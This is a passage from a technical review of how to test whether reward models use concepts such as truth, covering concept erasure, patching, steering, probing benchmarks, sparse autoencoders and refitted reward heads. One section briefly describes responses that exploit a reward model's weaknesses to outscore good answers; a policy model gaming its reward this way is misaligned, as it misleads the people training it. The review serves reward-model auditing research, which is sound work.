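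INLP and RLACE remove the concept. RLACE looks for the smallest subspace whose removal stops linear probes from predicting the concept. The other methods are counterfactual, meaning they switch the concept to its opposite value. AlterRep uses INLP's probes but pushes the hidden state across their decision boundaries. FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack, borrowed from research on fooling classifiers, use the gradient of a nonlinear probe to change the hidden state until the probe predicts the opposite value. The table shows the results for BERT's last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting.

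| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | linear, counterfactual | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | nonlinear, counterfactual | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | nonlinear, counterfactual | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | nonlinear, counterfactual | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | linear, removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | linear, removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

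The nonlinear methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12, while INLP and RLACE came last in nearly every layer. More reliable edits also tended to change BERT's behaviour more. Before editing, 98.6 per cent of BERT's verb choices were right. AlterRep, applied to the last layer, reversed nearly all the choices at most settings.

Canby and colleagues argue that the most serious objections to this kind of experiment, including those of Kumar and colleagues, apply mainly to removal. Their results support this for completeness but not for collateral damage to other features, which was Kumar and colleagues' complaint. In the last layer, the removal methods INLP and RLACE did the least such damage, and the nonlinear counterfactual methods did the most. Canby and colleagues also object that earlier work showed only what a model can learn to use if it is fine-tuned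 again after removal. That objection doesn't apply to Kumar and colleagues' main INLP experiments, which kept the classifier frozen.

The low completeness of the removal methods may partly reflect how Canby and colleagues measured it. No English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural, so the validation probes were never trained on anything like an erased state. As Canby and colleagues suggest, the probes may therefore make confident but meaningless predictions on erased states. Refitting a probe on these states would help to distinguish leftover information from errors by the original probe.

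*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) used the same measurements on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On the verb task, AlterRep scored 0.77 for reliability, PGD 0.47 and FGSM 0.42. The paper's own method scored 0.87 and needs no probe to guide the edit. It moves the hidden state in the direction that raises the model's score for one verb form and lowers it for the other. The study didn't include INLP or RLACE, so whether removal also does worse in larger models remains untested.

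Adding a positive multiple of the reward head's weight vector w_r to the state h always raises the score, but it is a poor way to find out what the score depends on. With the toy head w_r = (2, −2), adding w_r to the state of a true response, (q + 1, 1), gives (q + 3, −1). The score rises by 8, and the probe (0, 1) now classifies the response as false. An auditor could conclude that the head rewards falsehood, although its score doesn't depend on truth.

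### Compensation by later layers

Even a clean removal can leave the output nearly unchanged if later layers restore what is missing. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter language model as it completed 1,209 factual statements, such as ones about which sport a named person plays. They disabled one attention layer at a time by replacing its output with the output it produced on other prompts. They then measured the score of the token the model had originally ranked first.

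When an attention layer's contribution to the top token's score was removed, a later attention layer often increased its own contribution. The researchers named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. The late MLPs, which normally push the top token's score down, also pushed it down less after the removal. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score.

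A removal experiment has to distinguish a component's direct effect, measured with everything later held fixed, from its total effect, measured with later components free to respond. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) defines self-repair as the difference between the two. If an attention head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's score, but removing the head lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair after removing single heads in several model families on ordinary text. It was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens, and sometimes removing a head improved the prediction.

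Normalisation can cause some self-repair even if no later layer changes its behaviour. Removing a head's output usually makes the final hidden state shorter, and normalisation then scales up what remains. Suppose the score is 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and the rescaling factor is 1.02. The new score is 1.02 × 9.5 = 9.69, a fall of 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that normalisation offsets about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect in many layers. This can also happen to a reward model's scores.

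Both studies removed components rather than concepts, and McGrath and colleagues list as an open question whether networks restore features in the same way. An auditor who erases truth at a middle layer can fit new probes at the later layers to check whether it has returned. If it has, an unchanged score is little evidence of whether the model uses it. Erasing the concept at every layer, as Belrose and colleagues did with LEACE, keeps it from returning in linear form but makes collateral damage more likely to build up.

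The concept can also return from other tokens. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, studied how language models with up to 32 billion parameters still answer correctly when some words in the prompt are missing, misspelled or replaced. They copied hidden states from a run on the intact prompt into a run on the damaged one. In early layers, copying had the largest effect at the damaged words. In later layers, it had more effect at the intact words, and finally at the position where the model makes its prediction. In a small attention-only network trained on number sequences, disabling all eight heads in any one layer hardly reduced accuracy on average. This suggests that erasing truth from a reward model only at the last token of a middle layer may do little, because the token "Sydney" may still carry it forward.

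### Patching and steering

Activation patching deletes nothing. The auditor runs the model on two inputs, copies a hidden state from one run into the other, and lets the remaining layers finish. A common measure is the share of the output gap that the copy closes:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Here "clean" and "corrupted" are the outputs of the unmodified runs, and "patched" is the output when the corrupted run receives the clean state. A recovery near 1 shows that the clean state at that place is sufficient to restore the output. Copying the corrupted state into the clean run tests whether the clean state is necessary. The two tests can give different results. For example, if a model keeps two copies of a concept, each copy is sufficient but not necessary when the model can use either one, and necessary but not sufficient when it needs both.

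*Refit the Probe* patched the second-to-last layer of its pretrained Mamba model and recovered 97.5 per cent of the gap on parity. Deleting the probe's direction in the last layer had barely reduced the performance of the same kind of model, so that deletion alone would not have shown how much the hidden state mattered. But patching replaces everything in the state, not just parity. Patching the last layer recovered exactly 100 per cent, which was guaranteed because nothing after that layer reads any other position. Patching the final state of a reward model's last token would also recover 100 per cent, whatever the inputs.

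Patching can therefore test a particular concept only if the two inputs differ in that concept and little else. Steering adds a chosen vector to the hidden state, so it needs no second input when the auditor runs the test. It tests whether adding that vector is enough to change the output, and the result depends on the vector. The table shows three edits to the state of a true response in the toy example. A correct test should find no change for the head (2, −2) and a drop of 4 for the head (2, 0).

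| Edit | Hidden state | Score from (2, −2) | Score from (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (q + 1, 1) | 2q | 2q + 2 |
| Reverse the entry that the probe reads | (q + 1, −1) | 2q + 4 | 2q + 2 |
| Subtract Δμ = (2, 2) | (q − 1, −1) | 2q | 2q − 2 |
| Patch in a false response of equal quality | (q − 1, −1) | 2q | 2q − 2 |

Reversing the probe's entry gives the wrong answer for both heads, even though the edit would look complete when measured with the probe (0, 1). The selectivity measure would reveal the error, because a probe for quality, here (1, −1), gives q before the edit and q + 2 afterwards.

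### Hidden states that no input produces

Removal and steering can both create hidden states that no text would produce, and training doesn't prepare a network to handle such states sensibly. Rushing and Nanda recommend keeping interventions close to normal activity. They advise against replacing a component's output with zeros because this changes the length of the hidden state the most. They also suggest holding the normalisation factor fixed, or patching only the path between two components instead of everything downstream.

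Erasure has this problem even when it is complete and selective. LEACE turns the toy state into (q, 0), although every real response has +1 or −1 in the second entry. A linear head handles this correctly, but an MLP may not. An MLP that penalises only negative values would score every erased response as if it were true, and one that rewards only positive values would score them all as if they were false. The gap between true and false responses disappears in both cases, but the average score rises in the first case and falls in the second. An auditor should therefore measure the gap rather than changes in individual scores.

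Large steps can also mislead, because a steering effect measured at one strength may not hold at another. Garg and Beck moved hidden states in stages from their values on an intact prompt towards their values on a damaged one, and compared the model's output with a linear prediction. The prediction was close a quarter of the way along, but at the full distance it was far off for prompts that the model went on to get wrong, with errors several times larger than for the others.

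Swapping only part of a hidden state can create an effect that the concept itself doesn't have. *Refit the Probe* cites a 2024 result by Makelov and colleagues, who showed that such a swap can act through a normally dormant pathway. Suppose the first entry of the hidden state h is truth, +1 or −1, the second is 0 for every real response, and the reward head is (0, 2). Every real response then scores 0. An auditor takes the state of a false response, (−1, 0), and replaces its component along (1, 1) with that of a true response, (1, 0). The result is (0, 1), which scores 2, so truth appears to raise the reward. Copying the true response's whole state gives (1, 0), which still scores 0. When a partial swap changes the score more than the full swap does, there is reason to suspect that the effect comes from the intervention rather than the concept.

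## What reward models encode and what their scores depend on

Most studies of reward models either fit probes to the final hidden state, which measures what the model encodes, or compare a concept's direction with the reward head, which measures what the head reads directly. To measure whether the score depends on a concept, a study has to change the input or the internal states, for example by removing the concept, and record the new score. Only a handful of studies have done this.

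### Six probing tasks

The largest study of encoding is MRMBench, the benchmark that includes the correctness probes of Huo and colleagues. It has six tasks, each with its own linear probe on the last token's final hidden state. The harmlessness labels come from a safety dataset, and the labels for the other five tasks come from HelpSteer, a collection of rated responses. Each task has an easy version with two classes and a hard version with three. The table gives percentage accuracy on the easy version for seven of the 35 models. The baselines had no reward training.

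| Model | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (baseline) | 80.4 | 66.3 | 69.4 | 67.0 | 89.1 | 79.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 89.0 | 70.8 | 72.7 | 70.1 | 90.8 | 81.9 |
| GPM-Llama-3.1-8B | 90.9 | 71.1 | 72.6 | 69.9 | 91.1 | 82.2 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat (baseline) | 78.1 | 61.3 | 66.4 | 68.3 | 86.4 | 80.5 |
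| UltraRM-13B | 54.5 | 74.5 | 72.6 | 90.9 | 82.2 | 71.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B (baseline) | 68.7 | 60.1 | 58.8 | 64.9 | 88.4 | 74.2 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 54.5 | 71.7 | 74.5 | 72.5 | 90.9 | 82.2 |

Huo and colleagues conclude that reward models capture human preferences in their representations, and the Skywork and GPM models beat their baseline on all six tasks. But some unrelated models have nearly identical scores. RM-Gemma-2B and a 3-billion-parameter reward model from another family agree to within 0.2 points on every task. UltraRM-13B has the same six scores, but the last five are out of place. Its helpfulness score matches the others' correctness score, its correctness score matches their coherence score, and so on. The most likely explanation is that someone misaligned the columns for UltraRM, and that all three models' probes gave the same answer to nearly every test example.

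The recurring scores, including the 74.5 for correctness, are almost certainly majority-class rates. Huo and colleagues don't give the share of each class in the test data, but comparing the two versions of the benchmark supports this reading. Both versions define "helpful" in the same way, so a probe that always predicts "helpful" should get the same score on both, and RM-Gemma-2B scores 71.7 per cent each time. Both also define "coherent" in the same way, and four reward models score 72.6 on the hard version. On harmlessness, RM-Gemma-2B scores 54.5 on the easy version and 45.5 on the hard one. These add up to 100, as they would if the probe always predicted "harmful" on one version and "harmless" on the other.

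Few of the results are much better than these rates. Leaving out UltraRM's misplaced scores, no model beats a constant guess by more than 0.3 points on coherence, complexity or verbosity. The best score for correctness is 77.2, 2.7 points above the constant guess. With 1,038 test responses the standard error is about 1.4 points, and this is the best of 35 models, so the gain could be luck. The margin is wide only for harmlessness, where GPM scores 90.9 against 54.5 for a constant guess, and still reaches 87.3 with three classes. MRMBench is good evidence that some reward models encode harmfulness more readably than their baseline, but it provides little evidence about whether they encode correctness.

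A probe can score below the majority rate even when the information is present. About 60 per cent of the responses in the correctness training data were correct, against about 75 per cent in the test data, so even an informative probe would answer "incorrect" too often. A rise in accuracy can also be misleading. Accuracy on verbosity rises from 79.1 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to 82.2 for GPM, but 82.2 is the majority rate, so the GPM probe may have stopped telling the classes apart. AUC doesn't depend on the class shares, so reporting it would show whether each probe distinguishes the classes.

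### Did reward training erase harmlessness from UltraRM?

The harmlessness probe scores 54.5 on UltraRM-13B and 78.1 on its baseline. Reward training could have destroyed information, but the baseline may not be the model that UltraRM was trained from, and the probe may have had too little training. Huo and colleagues trained each probe for one pass through the data, in batches of 128, with a learning rate of at most 0.00005, which makes 96 steps for harmlessness. Adam, the usual optimiser, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so if they used Adam, no weight could have moved by much more than 0.005. Whether that is enough depends on the size of the hidden states, which varies between models.

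Results for another model show that some of the probes were undertrained. On harmlessness, RM-Mistral-7B scored 67.3 per cent with two classes and 79.3 per cent with three. The three-class task splits "harmful" into two grades, so merging them would turn the three-class probe into a two-class probe that is right at least 79.3 per cent of the time. The final hidden state therefore contained information that the original two-class probe missed. UltraRM's low score could have the same cause. Training its probe until the loss stops falling would test this with little compute.

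### The same hidden states with different heads

Even a perfectly trained probe would not measure whether the reward head uses a concept, and two models in MRMBench happen to show this. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built ArmoRM, the reward model with 19 separate scores, by freezing the layers of an existing reward model, FsfairX. They trained only a new linear layer for the 19 scores and the gating network that combines them, so the two models compute the same hidden states.

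As expected, ArmoRM and FsfairX have identical MRMBench results on all six hard tasks and are within 1.5 points of each other on the easy ones. But on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score, ArmoRM gets 89.0 and FsfairX 83.6. On the reasoning questions, they get 97.3 and 86.4. The difference comes entirely from how the output layers use the hidden states, which a probe can't detect.

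Huo and colleagues report that probe accuracy predicts how useful a reward model is. They trained ten reward models, using two base models and five amounts of preference data, and then used each to train a policy with PPO. The correlation between probe accuracy and the policy's win rate was above 0.8 for every quality. But more data and a larger base model could easily improve both the hidden states and the head, so the correlation doesn't show that encoding a quality is enough to make a reward model useful. Adding pairs that differ only in the head, like ArmoRM and FsfairX, would make the test harder.

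### Distance to a cluster centre

Huo and colleagues also propose inference-time probing, a method meant to identify the qualities that a reward model relies on when it scores a particular response. For each quality, they cluster the hidden states of labelled examples and compute the centre of each cluster. They then measure the distance from a new response's hidden state to each centre, and interpret a short distance as strong reliance on that quality.

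This method can't measure reliance on truth because it doesn't use the reward head. In the toy example, where h = (q + c, c), the centres for true and false responses are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). A true response of average quality (q = 0) lies exactly on the first centre, so the method gives the strongest possible reliance, whether the head is (2, 0), which rewards truth, or (2, −2), which ignores it. A true response with q = 3 has the state (4, 1), which is 3 away from the nearest centre, so reliance appears weak. Yet under the head (2, 0), truth adds 2 points to the score of both responses.

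The distance measures how typical a response is. Huo and colleagues found that the question "How to make a pipe bomb?" produced states close to the harmlessness centres. Those centres come from the safety dataset, so the result may only show that the question resembles others in that dataset.

The method's practical success fits this reading. Discarding samples far from every centre during PPO raised the policy's win rate from 57.3 to 62.5 per cent, while discarding the same number at random lowered it to 54.3. In a follow-up, two clusters per quality gave a win rate of 63.5 per cent. A single cluster per quality gave 63.0, even though it makes almost no use of the labels, since its centre is the average of all examples whatever their label. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from ignoring rewards for unusual responses.

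### What ArmoRM's labelled scores measure

ArmoRM produces 19 named scores, such as "truthfulness" and "is_safe". Each is a linear probe that Wang and colleagues fitted by regression to ratings from eight datasets. The final score combines them, so the model uses what the probes have found. Each name identifies the ratings that a score was trained to predict, but the score may depend on other features that correlate with those ratings.

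Length is the clearest example. Wang and colleagues found that most of the scores correlated strongly with verbosity. They corrected this by subtracting a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the others:

adjusted score = score − λ · verbosity score

They chose λ separately for each score so that the adjusted score had no rank correlation with verbosity on one reference dataset. An adjusted score may still rise or fall with length on other data or for particular kinds of prompt.

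The weights can also be hard to reconcile with the scores' names. In *Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model*, the description published with the model, Wang and colleagues give an example in which the user asks for synonyms of "beautiful". Although the request has nothing to do with code, the score with the largest weight is "code-complexity", at 0.199, followed by verbosity at −0.109 and instruction-following at 0.079. The gating network was trained only to predict preferences, so it can give weight to any score that helps, even when the prompt is very different from the data that gave the score its name.

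A fair test of whether a reward model's scores measure the qualities they are named for needs pairs of responses that human raters judged to differ in one quality and to be about equal in the others. Fitting a new probe to predict whether a response's truthfulness score is above the median doesn't test this. The score is already a linear function of the final hidden state, so a perfect probe exists by construction, and any errors reflect how the auditor fitted the probe. Comparing each score with people's overall preferences doesn't work either, because an accurate verbosity score should disagree with annotators who like short answers.

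### Splitting the score into contributions

Nadaf's *reward-lens* splits the score into direct contributions from the attention parts and MLPs. The split is exact only if it includes the final normalisation. In a Llama model, the contribution of a component with output c is

(1/s) · Σ w_j g_j c_j

where the sum runs over the entries of the vector, g_j is the learned constant for entry j, and s is the root mean square of the final hidden state before normalisation. Nadaf's library leaves out s and g when it projects intermediate states. Leaving out s rescales all the contributions to one response by the same factor, but that factor differs between responses. Leaving out g is more serious, because it changes the direction that the components are compared with. Nadaf reports that the layer at which preferences form doesn't depend on this choice.

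The contributions are consistent across pairs, whatever their exact scale. In both the Skywork model and ArmoRM, the last layer's MLP was among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of 200 pairs, whether the pairs differed in helpfulness, safety or correctness. For one pair per quality, Nadaf also measured the effect of patching each component. The table shows the rank correlation between these effects and the contributions across the 64 components.

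| Quality that differs | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | 0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

Three of the six correlations are significant at the 5 per cent level, and all three are negative. These tests treat the 64 components as the sample, but for a claim about reward models in general, the sample is three pairs per model. Another three pairs might give a different average.

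Nadaf attributes the disagreement to redundancy, with parallel paths compensating when patching disables a late MLP. They can't compensate for the last layer's MLP, because only the normalisation and the head come after it. If patching replaces that MLP's output at the last token, the score has to change by the difference between its contributions to the two responses, apart from any effect of the normalisation, yet patching the late MLPs had almost no effect.

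One possible reason is that the last MLP contributes about equally to both responses, so its large contribution doesn't explain why one of them scored higher. Another is that the patch missed the last token. The library copies activations position by position from the start of the text and stops where the shorter text ends. If the response it copies from is shorter, the last token of the other response keeps its own activations, and patching the last MLP has no effect. In either case, the low correlation partly reflects how the two quantities were measured.

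The large effects in early layers need similar caution. Patching the first MLP moved the score by 30.31 units, while the average gap between the two responses in a helpfulness pair was 6.4. A change that large suggests the patched states resembled neither response. Nadaf's library can flag abnormal states by their Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a state is from the mean relative to the usual variation in each direction. But the default threshold is 2, and in 4,096 dimensions a normal state is typically about √4096 = 64 away, so the check would flag nearly every state.

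### Concept directions and the reward head

Nadaf also measured how six concepts relate to the head. For each concept, he averaged the difference in hidden state between positive and negative examples, scaled the result to length 1, and computed its cosine with w_r. He then added multiples of this vector, from −2 to 2, to the last token's hidden state and recorded the change in score per unit, which is the slope in the table.

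| Concept | Skywork cosine | Skywork slope | ArmoRM cosine | ArmoRM slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 0.074 | 0.0034 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | −0.052 | −0.0032 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 0.080 | 0.0079 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 0.047 | 0.0040 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 0.062 | 0.0063 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 0.080 | 0.0063 |

For the Skywork model, the slopes give the same information as the cosines, so they are not independent causal evidence. By default, the library extracts and adds the vectors at the final layer. Adding α times a unit vector v just before a linear head changes the score by α (w_r · v), which is α times the cosine times the length of w_r. The slope divided by the cosine should therefore be the same for every concept, and it varies only between 2.82 and 2.95. A small step in any direction at this layer, even a random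 one, would give an almost straight dose-response line, so the straight lines do not support Nadaf's interpretation that the model represents agreement as a linear direction. Adding the vectors at a middle layer would test something new, because the later layers could then alter the effect on the score.

For ArmoRM the ratio varies by more than a factor of two, because Nadaf computed the cosine with the average of the 19 weight vectors, while the real score depends on the gating. ArmoRM's slopes are about a hundredth of Skywork's, but its scores are smaller by about the same factor. A unit step towards helpfulness changes ArmoRM's score by about 10 per cent of its average gap in helpfulness pairs, which is 0.08, and changes Skywork's score by 13 per cent of its own average gap.

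All the Skywork cosines are far above the ±0.016 typical of random directions, so the head's score does depend on these vectors. It's less clear that they represent the concepts they are named after. Confidence and hedging are close to opposites, yet both have positive cosines with w_r. The positive examples may share some general quality that the negative ones lack. In a separate analysis, the directions for helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity had cosines between 0.53 and 0.92 with one another, so they also overlap considerably. Eldagla and colleagues found that a concept's direction depends partly on which language model wrote the contrasting examples, which is another source of error. They recommend naming that model or averaging over several.

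Nadaf's comparisons of whole responses score two versions of an answer that differ in one respect, so they measure the effect on the reward model's actual output. Skywork gave lower scores to the more confident versions and to the longer ones, although the cosines for confidence and verbosity are positive. The signs would have to agree if both measurements used the same matched pairs and the hidden states were taken after normalisation, because w_r · Δμ would then be the average difference in score.

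Comparing whole responses gives better evidence of whether a reward model uses a concept, but these comparisons include only two pairs for confidence and three for length. Their effect sizes are the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences, so they can be large when the differences are small but similar. Differences of −1.0 and −1.4, for example, give an effect size of −4.2. The reported value of −5.82 for sycophancy therefore shows that two pairs gave similar results, but doesn't show that the penalty was large.

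### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders let researchers look for concepts that nobody thought to label. In *interpreting preference models w sparse autoencoders*, Riggs applied them to six layers of the older reward model with about 7 billion parameters, with about 32,000 features per layer. He used a linear approximation to pick the 300 features likely to affect the score most, then removed each in turn and ran the rest of the model. Because each removal could change what the later layers computed, the resulting change in score measures how much the model uses that feature.

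Removing a feature for "I don't know" raised the score of one response from 4.79 to 6.02 and didn't change the score of the alternative, where the feature was inactive. Other features lowered the score for web addresses or repeated text. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about France's capital raised its score, and removing four related features reversed only part of the gain. Riggs tested the repetition features on five questions with several paraphrases each. Removing them had a large effect on exact repeats, a small effect on paraphrases and no effect on the control answers.

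But the features rarely explained the whole difference in score, even when Riggs removed several at once. He also found influential features for films and famous people that he couldn't exploit by editing prompts. He looked only at the 2,000 pairs with the largest score gaps, out of about 155,000, so he probably missed features with smaller effects.

The penalty for web addresses shows how a reward head can learn a poor proxy for quality. A reader found 940 training pairs in which only the rejected response contained "https://" and 199 in which only the preferred one did. Penalising addresses would correctly rank 83 per cent of those pairs, even though a link doesn't make an answer worse.

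Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model, SARM, whose score depends on such features by design. They cut a language model off at its middle layer, attached the encoder of a sparse autoencoder, and trained a linear head on the features:

r = Σ w_i z_i

where z_i is the activation of feature i. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama that gives 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any response. A feature with a weight near zero is one that the head ignores, so an auditor can read the answer from a list. GPT-4o named the features from texts that activated them. One for calculations and programming has a positive weight, and one for harmful advice has a negative one.

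To test whether they could control the model, Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of one safety feature by a constant. Scores rose for good answers to safety prompts and hardly changed for anything else, including bad answers to the same prompts. Part of this result is guaranteed, because multiplying w_i by k changes the score by (k − 1) w_i z_i, which is zero wherever the feature is inactive. The new finding is that this feature is active mainly on the responses it should pick out.

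The design doesn't seem to reduce accuracy. The largest SARM model scored 73.6 on *RewardBench 2*, compared with 71.8 for the Skywork model, and replacing the trained encoder with a random one reduced SARM's score to 68.4. But the design doesn't reveal which concepts the layers below the encoder use. Those layers could detect whether an answer is true and pass on only a general signal of quality.

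### Probing a concept and then erasing it

The closest match to amnesic probing in a reward model is *One Bias After Another*. It uses mean projection to delete a bias direction p, a vector of length 1, from the last token's hidden state just before the head. At that point in the network, erasing a direction from the state is the same as erasing it from the head:

w_r · (h − (p · h) p) = (w_r − (w_r · p) p) · h

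The experiment therefore measures what the head uses directly and does not measure any effect the bias had in earlier layers. *HARVE* (2026) and *BiasReducer* (2026) change w_r itself.

These studies aim to correct known biases, not to find concepts that a model encodes but that don't affect its score. *HARVE*'s method can't find such concepts, because it estimates each direction from pairs in which the model wrongly scored a response that exploits a weakness above a good one. If δ is the shift from the good response to the exploitative one, w_r · δ is positive in every such pair, so the average shift also has a positive product with w_r. For a concept that didn't affect the score, the product would be near zero.

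No one appears to have published a full amnesic-probing experiment on a reward model. Such an experiment would erase a concept such as truth at successive layers and compare the scores with those after a control erasure. In the Skywork model, layers 9 to 14 would be a sensible place to start, since patching attention there had the largest effects on the one pair that differed in correctness. The concept would have to be erased from the answer's tokens as well as the last token.

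## Changing which encoded concepts the reward head uses

Amnesic probing tests whether a model uses a concept by removing it. An auditor can also try to make the score depend on a concept by freezing the layers and fitting a new head to labels that depend on it. In the toy example, where h = (q + c, c), the head (2, −2) gives the score 2q, which doesn't depend on truth. If new annotators reward quality and truth equally, so that their preferences follow 2q + 2c, refitting gives the head (2, 0). The score then depends on truth, although the hidden states haven't changed.

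A refitted head is a linear probe, so its success alone shows only that the information was linearly available. But the old and new heads receive the same states, so if only the new head's output varies with the concept, the old head must have ignored the concept or given it too little weight.

### Refitting the last layer of image classifiers

The method comes from research on spurious correlations, where a cue predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. In the standard version of the waterbird data, only 240 of 4,795 training images show a bird against a background that doesn't match its habitat. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network normally on such data, then replaced its last layer with a logistic regression. They fitted the regression to the frozen states, using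 a small held-out set in which every combination of label and cue was equally common.

The table shows percent accuracy before and after the refit. The worst group is the combination of label and cue on which the classifier is least accurate.

| Dataset | Task | Spurious cue | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Background | 74.9 → 92.9 | 98.1 → 94.2 |
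| CelebA | Blond hair or not | Gender | 46.9 → 88.3 | 95.3 → 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | Relation between two sentences | Negation words | 65.9 → 74.7 | 82.8 → 82.1 |
| CivilComments | Toxic comment or not | Mention of a social group | 55.6 → 70.1 | 92.1 → 87.2 |

Average accuracy falls because the cue helps on typical examples. On Waterbirds, the refit slightly beat group DRO, which reached 91.4 per cent. Group DRO trains the whole network to do well on the group where it performs worst.

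By the definition used here, the old head used the bird concept all along but gave it too little weight. When Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, even a network trained only on birds over matching backgrounds got about 94 per cent on its worst group with its original head. The same network got 38.4 per cent with the backgrounds present. Its score for each class was roughly the sum of a part due to the bird and a part due to the background, so a misleading background could outweigh the bird.

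Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, applied the refit to networks trained in different ways. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8 per cent with ordinary training and 90.6 per cent with group DRO. After the refit, it was 91.1 and 90.0 per cent respectively. Group DRO had apparently produced a better last layer than ordinary training, but a representation of birds that was only about as good.

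As a control, they also refitted a head on a network pretrained on general photographs but never trained on Waterbirds. It reached 88.2 per cent, compared with 92.9 per cent after training on Waterbirds, so most of what the refit recovered came from pretraining. The same control for a reward model is to refit a head on the original language model.

### When refitting fails

Refitting the head can't recover a concept that training never built into the last hidden state. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on images with a handwritten digit in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half, where either half predicted the label perfectly. The network relied on the digit, and a refitted head couldn't recover the vehicle well. Refitting did work when the digit matched the label in only 99 per cent of the images, or when the bottom half was easier to recognise.

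*Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) proves that if a spurious feature is strong enough, a two-layer network learns it quickly while the weights for the real feature stay close to their random starting values. According to *Freeze then Train* (2022), ordinary training learns the real features only when they are much less noisy than the spurious ones. Otherwise, it can make the network's features worse than they were after pretraining.

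The hidden state can also encode a concept too weakly for the reward head to use. Suppose it stores truth as 0.1c plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. To give truth a full point, the head needs a weight of 10, which also increases the noise's standard deviation to a full point.

Another possible obstacle is neural collapse, in which the states of all training examples in a class shrink towards the class mean. If the collapse were complete, no new head could separate examples within a class by any other concept. Earlier layers might still represent the concept, so a failed refit doesn't show that the network never represented it. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) studies how neural collapse interacts with refitting.

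### New heads on a frozen reward model

ArmoRM and FsfairX share their hidden states but differ in their heads, and comparing them showed that a new head can raise accuracy on reasoning questions by about 11 points. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) made a more detailed comparison in *Multi-Head ProbeRM*. They trained two Qwen3 language models on 95,017 preference pairs to produce ordinary single-head reward models. Then they froze the layers and fitted five linear heads to ratings of accuracy, compliance with instructions, clarity, coverage and fidelity to context. Two larger language models had supplied these ratings for 18,800 responses. The new reward is the average of the five heads' outputs.

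The table shows the mean accuracy, in per cent, on four benchmarks that test whether a reward model ranks responses correctly.

| Head and hidden states | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Original head | 61.25 | 62.46 |
| Five new heads | 66.02 | 68.06 |
| Five new heads, last layer only | 65.18 | 67.88 |
| One new head, fitted to the average rating | 65.85 | 66.98 |
| Five new heads, no preference training | 64.68 | 66.00 |

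The last row resembles the Waterbirds control. New heads on a language model not trained on preference pairs beat the trained reward model's own head by about 3.5 points. Preference training then added only 1.3 to 2.1 points. Much of the information the new heads used was evidently already in the model after pretraining, and the original head used it poorly.

The new heads differ from the original in both their training labels and their inputs, so the comparison isn't a clean test of the head. The original was trained on people's choices between responses, which indicate quality only indirectly, while the new heads were trained on direct ratings from strong models. The new heads also use more input. Even the "last layer only" version uses the average state over the answer's tokens as well as the final token's state. Training a single head on the ratings, using only the original head's input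 vector, would separate the effect of the labels from that of the extra input.

The 8-billion-parameter version averaged 68.06 per cent, compared with 64.70 for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, a separately developed reward model. It scored 3 to 8 points higher on three benchmarks but lower on *RewardBench 2*, with 69.5 against 71.5.

A reward can include a head named "accuracy" and still depend little on accuracy. Wang, Wu and colleagues used a language model to make 200 good responses worse in one respect at a time, and people checked the edits. Making responses less accurate lowered the accuracy score by 0.15 on a scale from 1 to 5, and every other score by less, so the reward fell by less than 0.15. Making them less clear lowered the clarity score by 0.93 and the compliance score by 0.86, and these two drops alone take 0.36 off the reward. The clarity edits may have been more drastic,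 but on this evidence the repaired reward still penalises an unclear answer more than an inaccurate one.

### Deleting a bias from the head

A repair can also reduce the reward head's weight on a concept it should ignore. *One Bias After Another* does this by removing a bias direction from the final hidden state, which in effect removes it from w_r. For length, the direction is the average difference between the hidden states of long and short correct solutions to the same school mathematics problems. For uncertainty, it is the average difference between the hidden states of answers phrased as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is ..." and "The answer is ...".

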